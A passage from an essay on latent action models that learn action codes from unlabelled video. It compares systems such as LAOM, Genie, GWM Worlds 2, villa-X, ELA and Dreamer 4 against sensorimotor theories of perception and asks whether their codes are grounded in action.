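The new model used no labels to shape its codes, yet it came close to the labelled version of LAOM in control, and its codes responded less to the background. With a decoder trained on all the labels, it scored slightly higher than the labelled LAOM. A linear probe still recovered the commands more accurately from the labelled model on three of the four bodies. Even so, the title of Nikulin and colleagues' paper now looks too strong, because latent action learning on these tasks can cope with distractors without action labels, as long as it has another way to favour the body.

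Action labels have a larger advantage on real robots. On one standard set of recordings, the error in recovering the hand's movement from discrete codes fell from 0.75 to 0.50 with Xie and colleagues' method, and to 0.28 with training on the true actions.

Nobody labelled the hopper for Xie and colleagues' model, but they chose a training objective that favours things whose local appearance changes distinctively from moment to moment, so whether the model discovers the agent depends on what counts as discovery. The model measures change using frozen features from DINOv2. A jointed body in front of a passing scene fits the objective well. A car or a thrown ball keeps its shape as it moves, so the method may be less suited to finding it. The model might respond more to someone dancing behind a slow robot arm than to the arm. Xie and colleagues say that the objective favours the agent when the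 agent's changes are more distinctive.

Within these limits, the model's codes still captured the body's changes more than the background's when the background videos ran up to 16 times faster. At that speed, the probe's error was 1.50, compared with 3.40 for LAOM.

*Reconstructing Is Not Acting* relies on a similar assumption, that the agent is what moves most conspicuously. In two sample clips, its learned queries concentrated on the places with the most conspicuous movement. A probe recovered a robot's commands in the Push-T task slightly more accurately from its codes than from DiLA's, with an error of 0.007 compared with 0.009. But much of the training video shows hands handling objects or a robot arm at work, so the people who selected the footage had already done some of the work of separating the agent's movement from other changes.

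The remedies range from naming the agent's actions to describing, in general terms, what an agent tends to look like. In the second case, the model finds the body by itself, but only because the body fits the description. If two identical hoppers stood side by side, each controlled by a different expert program, both would fit equally well and the method would not favour either.

### Animals have help too

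A defender of the models could call this standard unfair, because animals don't work out the difference from raw sensation alone either. They inherit nerves that signal the position of their limbs, and many have circuits that copy their motor commands. Kellman and colleagues argued that infants' ability to deal with motion may be partly unlearned. It therefore seems inconsistent to disqualify a model for relying on an outline drawn by an engineer but not a kitten for relying on evolved wiring.

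The reply is right that needing help is not an objection in itself. People also fall back on rules of thumb like those in the models. One such rule, which can be learned from video alone, is that when a large part of the view shifts at once, the viewer is moving. This is why a passenger in a stationary train may feel it start when the train alongside pulls away.

However, the two kinds of help provide different information. An outline marks where a particular body is in the image, and a preference for distinctive changes picks out things that behave like bodies. A command copy records what the agent has just tried to do and contains no information about what the agent looks like, so it remains useful when the agent puts on gloves, picks up a stick or controls a submarine through a screen. It also records attempts that have no visible effect, such as walking into a wall.

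Action labels come closest to this, since they record commands. LAOM with labels is a little like an animal that has a copy of its command for one step in every 40. The labels improve LAOM, which supports the sensorimotor view that the motor side of the relation contains information that is hard to get from images. Head-camera video has no commands to record, so Nikulin and colleagues suggest that a program that tracks the wearer's hands could provide a substitute. Hand tracking would be more like a sense of where one's limbs are than a copy of a command.

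But these labels are copies of somebody else's commands, so they help with lawfulness but not with ownership. The expert's hopper is as much a part of the model's outside world as the video playing behind it.

Bahrick and Watson's five-month-olds could make the kind of distinction the two hoppers would require, because they were moving while they watched. Someone controlling one hopper could likewise tell which one it was by bending its leg and watching which hopper's leg bent.

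## What is added when someone acts with the codes

Unlike the person who picks out her own hopper, a latent action model has no control to press during training. On the view about timing, the codes start to ground something only when someone issues a command that selects a code and the consequences come back to them. The one issuing commands could be a person at a keyboard or a robot, and a robot may or may not change what it has learned when a result differs from the prediction.

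### A player learns the buttons

A person gives Genie a starting picture and can then choose among eight numbered codes, whose effects are unexplained. She tries 3 and the character runs right, then 5 and it jumps. She also learns more than what each code does. Bruce and colleagues showed that Genie reproduces parallax, so when the character runs, she sees near scenery slide past faster than distant scenery. In the version for robot videos, repeating one code for ten steps deformed a bag of crisps.

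These are sensorimotor contingencies for the player, with button presses as the movements. She meets all three conditions, because the effects are lawful, the presses are her own, and she uses what she knows to get across a pit.

Genie learns nothing from the session because its weights stay fixed during play, and it works on sequences of 16 frames, which cover 1.6 seconds. In the submarine story, the player is the engineer, and Genie is the submarine together with the sea. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025), in *Genie 3*, describe a later model in much the same way. They had a program called SIMA pursue goals in generated worlds by sending navigation commands. Genie 3, like any other environment, received the commands but no information about the goals.

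The comparison with the sea isn't perfect, because Genie learned from video how platform games respond and can get this wrong, so it contains something like knowledge of the contingencies. But like O'Regan and Noë's broken missile, it doesn't use its images to guide anything, so by their standard only the player gains mastery.

A user's success with the codes is weak evidence that they match the original players' controls. If code 3 moved a cat instead of the character, she could become just as skilled at moving the cat. She only needs the codes to have consistent effects, whether or not anyone in the training videos had such controls. She also learns how Genie behaves, which may differ from how the things it depicts behave. If walking into a wall made the wall swell in the generated world, she would learn to expect the swelling.

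### What current generators learn from

Bruce and colleagues trained Genie without any record of commands, so the model learned from video what its codes do. Such conclusions are harder to draw about newer interactive generators. Google DeepMind (2024) introduced Genie 2 as a model that people or programs could play with a keyboard and mouse. Genie 3 accepts navigation commands and typed requests, such as a change in the weather, but Parker-Holder and Fruchter do not disclose what action signals they trained it on.

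Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026) announced *Genie 4* in October 2026, with sound and with steering by Google's Gemini models. According to Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* product page, users can move the camera, add characters and change the weather by describing what they want. A list of inputs doesn't show how a model learned to respond to them, because engineers could train it on recorded key presses from the start, or infer codes from video and connect a keyboard afterwards.

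*Introducing GWM Worlds 2* (2026), from Runway, another maker of video generators, is more specific. It describes fine-tuning an existing audio and video model on two kinds of action signal. One is a written description of each action, with its start and end times, addressed to either a character or the scene. The other is the camera's movement and rotation at every frame. A user can later assign a recurring action to a key, but the action is already described in words, so the user doesn't have to discover what the key does.

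This training format supplies much of what a latent action model has to infer. It separates the viewer's movement from events in the scene and specifies who performs each action. The success of GWM Worlds 2 is therefore not evidence that a model can discover actions by watching, though it may be an excellent simulator.

Typed events also raise the question of whose actions they are. With GWM Worlds 2, one person can play a desert survivor while another, acting as director, turns the sunset into a starry night. The new sky is exogenous for the survivor but a consequence of the director's own typing. Parker-Holder and Fruchter list a related limitation of Genie 3, that such events "are not necessarily performed by the agent itself". If executed commands are enough for grounding, a person can have sensorimotor contingencies that involve the weather, as long as she controls it through the keyboard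 and not through her body in the scene.

### A controller between commands and codes

A robot arm's commands specify distances and directions, so someone has to translate them before the arm can use a latent action model. Garrido and colleagues trained a small network, the controller, to do this:

*z* = controller(*a*, *o*)

Here *a* is the robot's command and *o* is the frame before the movement. The controller learned from robot recordings that included the commands. For each step, the inverse model inferred a code from the frames before and after, and the controller learned to produce the same code without seeing the later frame. The inverse and forward models had learned only from YouTube videos.

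Garrido and colleagues trained controllers for two sets of recordings: DROID, in which a fixed camera films a robot arm, and RECON, in which the camera moves through the scene.

A controller given only the command produced a code that left the arm still. The codes describe movement relative to the camera, and different recordings show the arm from different sides. For example, reaching forward might look like a movement to the right from one camera, with code +1, and to the left from another, with code −1. If both views are equally common, the prediction with the smallest squared error is 0, which means no movement. Giving the controller the earlier frame as well solves the problem because the frame shows where the camera is.

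With the controller in place, a planner can search for commands that lead to a goal picture. It draws 300 random sequences of three commands, and the controller and forward model predict where each would end. The planner keeps the ten sequences whose predicted endings are closest to the goal, draws 300 new ones like them, and repeats this for 15 rounds. Garrido and colleagues scored each plan by comparing its total movement with the recorded movement and adding the errors along the three axes.

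| Model behind the planner | Commands used to train the forward model | Planning error on robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| Best noisy codes | No | 0.10 m |
| Best sparse codes | No | 0.13 m |
| Best discrete codes | No | 0.14 m |
| V-JEPA 2-AC | Yes | 0.15 m |
| Best model trained on commands | Yes | 0.05 m |

The best codes beat one model trained on recorded commands but had twice the error of another. The error depended heavily on the bottleneck, and the most tightly limited noisy codes missed by 0.49 metres. On the navigation task, the lowest error with the codes was 0.40, compared with 0.35 for a world model trained on commands and 0.52 for a policy that didn't plan with a world model.

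Much of the remaining gap on the robot arm seems to come from unfamiliar footage. When Garrido and colleagues added robot videos to the latent action model's training, still without the commands, the lowest error fell to 0.06 metres. Using labels to train only the controller then worked nearly as well as using them to train the whole world model.

The planner also failed when the arm started outside the picture, because the forward model then predicted no change whatever the command. This system had only the image, whereas a person whose hand is out of sight still feels where it is and can predict when it will come into view.

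The score compares planned movements with recorded ones, so no robot had to carry out the plans. The controller was trained on recordings of commands that had been executed. The test therefore connects codes to executed actions without requiring the system to encounter the consequences of its own actions.

### Robots trained with codes

Many robot builders use the codes as preparation instead. A network first learns to predict codes in plentiful video, then learns real commands from a smaller set of robot recordings. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *villa-X*, argue that codes learned from images alone are "physically ungrounded". Turning a wrist or closing a gripper changes few pixels but matters a great deal for control. They therefore add a second forward model, which predicts the robot's body instead of the picture:

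(*q′*, *a*) = body(*q*, *z*, *c*)

Here *q* is the robot's own state, such as its joint positions, and *q′* and *a* are its states and commands over the next few steps. The context *c* identifies the dataset and how often the robot receives commands. A code now has to help predict both what the camera will show and what the body will do. A cat walking past still affects the picture but doesn't help predict the joints, so the new objective favors encoding the robot's movements. Videos of people have no joint records, so training on them uses only the picture.

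A villa-X code therefore has to fit both the image and the body's state, much as the infants Bahrick and Watson studied matched what they saw with what they felt. Chen and colleagues measured the benefit by training three versions of their robot policy and testing them on two simulated robots.

| Training | Google robot | WidowX robot |
|---|---|---|
| No codes | 35.0% | 33.1% |
| Codes from images only | 57.4% | 32.3% |
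| Codes also trained on body states and commands | 58.5% | 40.8% |

On the Google robot, codes learned from images alone accounted for nearly all of the gain in success rate. On WidowX they brought no gain, and the policy improved only when the codes also had to predict signals from the robot's body. The improvement was clearest on the cube task, where success rose from 5.9 to 19.2 per cent. On the Google robot's drawer task, the image-only codes did slightly better than the codes that also predicted body signals. Body signals can evidently make codes more useful, but Chen and colleagues' general claim that image-only codes are ungrounded fits the WidowX results better than the Google robot results.

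In *ELA*, Hsu and Stone (2026) use a different method to connect codes to commands during training. Their decoder receives only the code and turns it into a short sequence of robot commands. They train it together with the inverse model, so the codes have to be easy to translate. They had 50 recordings for each of ten simulated tasks, and in the hardest test only five of each 50 included commands.

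Adding the codes to a standard imitation method raised its success rate from 31 to 54 per cent. Part of this gain may come from using more data, because the standard method could not use the 45 recordings without commands. A second comparison is more informative because it started from a method that did learn from all 50 recordings. Adding the codes to that method raised its success rate from 19 to 59 per cent.

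A robot can succeed after pretraining with latent action codes even if nobody has tied those codes to commands. In Tharwat, Nasser and colleagues' *Latent Action Pretraining Through World Modeling* (2025), a policy proposes codes from the current frame and an instruction, and a forward model tests them by predicting the next frames. Before the robot learns real commands, the engineers discard the forward model and replace the policy's last layer, which produced the codes. The other layers keep what they learned, but the policy no longer produces codes that could be tied to commands.

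Preparing only on videos of people still raised average success on five real tasks from 84 to 94 per cent. Each task had ten trials, so this is five more successes out of 50, and the exact size of the gain is uncertain. In simulation, preparing on robot videos without commands worked slightly better than preparing on the same videos with them. One of the two policies reached 93.7 per cent without commands and 92.7 per cent with them, and the other reached 93.0 and 91.9 per cent. Watching can therefore improve a later actor even when the codes play no part in its actions.

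### Does a mapping only add names?

Garrido and colleagues' results suggest an argument against the view that grounding begins with use. Training the controller does not change the forward model, so anything the system can predict about an arm reaching forward was already there, and the controller only attached names to it.

Learning which code goes with which button can require very little information. Picking one of the 40,320 ways to match eight codes with eight buttons takes about 15 bits, while Genie learned what the codes do from 30,000 hours of video. LAPO needed a few hundred labels to connect its codes to buttons. *ViPRA* (Routray, Pan and colleagues, 2025) used 100 to 200 demonstrations to turn a network trained on codes into a controller for a real robot. If grounding were a large part of what a perceiver has to learn, it would be surprising to learn it from so little data.

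The reply is that the learned structure isn't about anyone's movement until something maps the codes to a body's actions. Garrido and colleagues used models trained on the same kind of internet video for both the robot arm and the travelling camera. A code that shifts something to the left might describe the arm's movement in one case and part of the effect of turning the camera right in the other. Nothing in the forward model determines which it is. A paralysed patient's knowledge of how the window would look is about steps she herself would take, and in the model the controller provides this link to a particular body.

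The controller also limits what counts as an action. One of the codes learned from YouTube corresponds to a stranger coming through a door. The controller learns only codes that accompany some robot command, so it isn't trained to produce this one. This restores part of the limit that Poincaré's criterion depends on.

If a mapping from commands to codes added only names, one fixed list would work in every scene. Genie's lookup table for CoinRun worked well without any information about the scene, but a fixed mapping failed completely for Garrido and colleagues' robot arm. Their controller had to learn how each command looks from each camera position, which is a small part of the sensorimotor environment. In that case the mapping supplied knowledge that the codes did not contain.

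Knowledge of this kind can still come from recordings. The controller never sent a command and observed the arm's response, so a strict sensorimotor theorist could object that it has learned about a robot's movements without making any. The fact that the labels are easy to obtain doesn't answer this objection, which is about where the knowledge came from, not how much of it there is.

### Acting, sensing and revising

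A system that made its own movements could discover that a code doesn't do what the forward model predicts, and then correct the model. Several systems do part of this. LAPO can learn from the consequences of its own button presses, but its codes keep the meanings they acquired from video. ELA is more restrictive because Hsu and Stone freeze the inverse model and the decoder before the policy's final training, so the policy can only get better at choosing among existing codes.

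LingBot-VA 2.0, a robot system that Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control*, continuously senses the results of its actions. It learns codes from unlabelled web video and later predicts upcoming images while the robot is still carrying out earlier commands. Its predictions would drift away from reality if each were built only on the previous one, so each new camera image corrects the starting point for the next prediction. If the robot misses a cup, the system soon registers that the cup is still on the table. This correction doesn't retrain the codes or the forward model, so the same mistaken prediction could recur.

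A program can also practise inside a learned model. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* presents Dreamer 4, which learned to obtain diamonds in Minecraft without playing the game during training. It practised in a world model built from existing data and then succeeded in the real game, where the task takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. But the consequences of its actions during practice were the model's predictions, so practice alone could not have corrected an error in the model, such as allowing players to walk through walls.

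The sprite on its strip shows what a full correction would involve. Suppose that code A means left, B means right and C means no change, and that the training videos never showed anyone pressing left at the left-hand end. With the sprite at that end, a program chooses A. The forward model predicts that the sprite will leave the strip, so the predicted frame is (0, 0, 0, 0, 0). The sprite doesn't move, so the actual frame is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and the squared error is 1.

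What the system learns from this depends on which code it stores with the two frames. If the inverse model labels them, the code is C, because nothing moved. The forward model already predicts the right frame for C, so the error disappears and the model learns nothing. If the system stores A, the code it chose, the error remains, and training can teach the forward model that A has no effect at the wall. Collecting more experience is therefore not enough if the inverse model still labels it.

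The chosen code has the same role here as the command copy in the classic account of reafference. After each action, the system can calculate what its command does not explain:

remainder = *o′* − forward(*o*, controller(*a*, *o*))

A change that the forward model did not predict may come from an error in the model or from something else moving, such as a cat. The system can tell these apart by repeating the action. Suppose a command moves the sprite by 1 each time, while the cat moves at random with a standard deviation of 2. Over 100 repetitions, the cat's average movement has a standard deviation of only 0.2, which is small compared with the command's effect of 1.

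Recorded commands would allow the same calculation if the recorded player had ignored the cat. But if that player always stepped in the same direction as the cat, no amount of labelled video could show which of the two movements the command had caused. A system that chooses its own actions can find out by stepping right while the cat goes left.

Changing the codes is riskier than changing the forward model. When Hsu and Stone tried to train the codes, policy and decoder together in the simplest way, the codes collapsed. The policy's training favoured codes that were easy to predict, even when they were of little use for predicting the robot's commands. In the extreme case, if every movement had the same code, the code would be perfectly predictable but useless. To fix this, they updated the policy and the latent action model in turn, keeping one fixed while the other learned, and aligned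 both with features from a frozen vision network. A robot that revised its codes through use would need a similar safeguard to preserve the distinctions between movements that have different effects.
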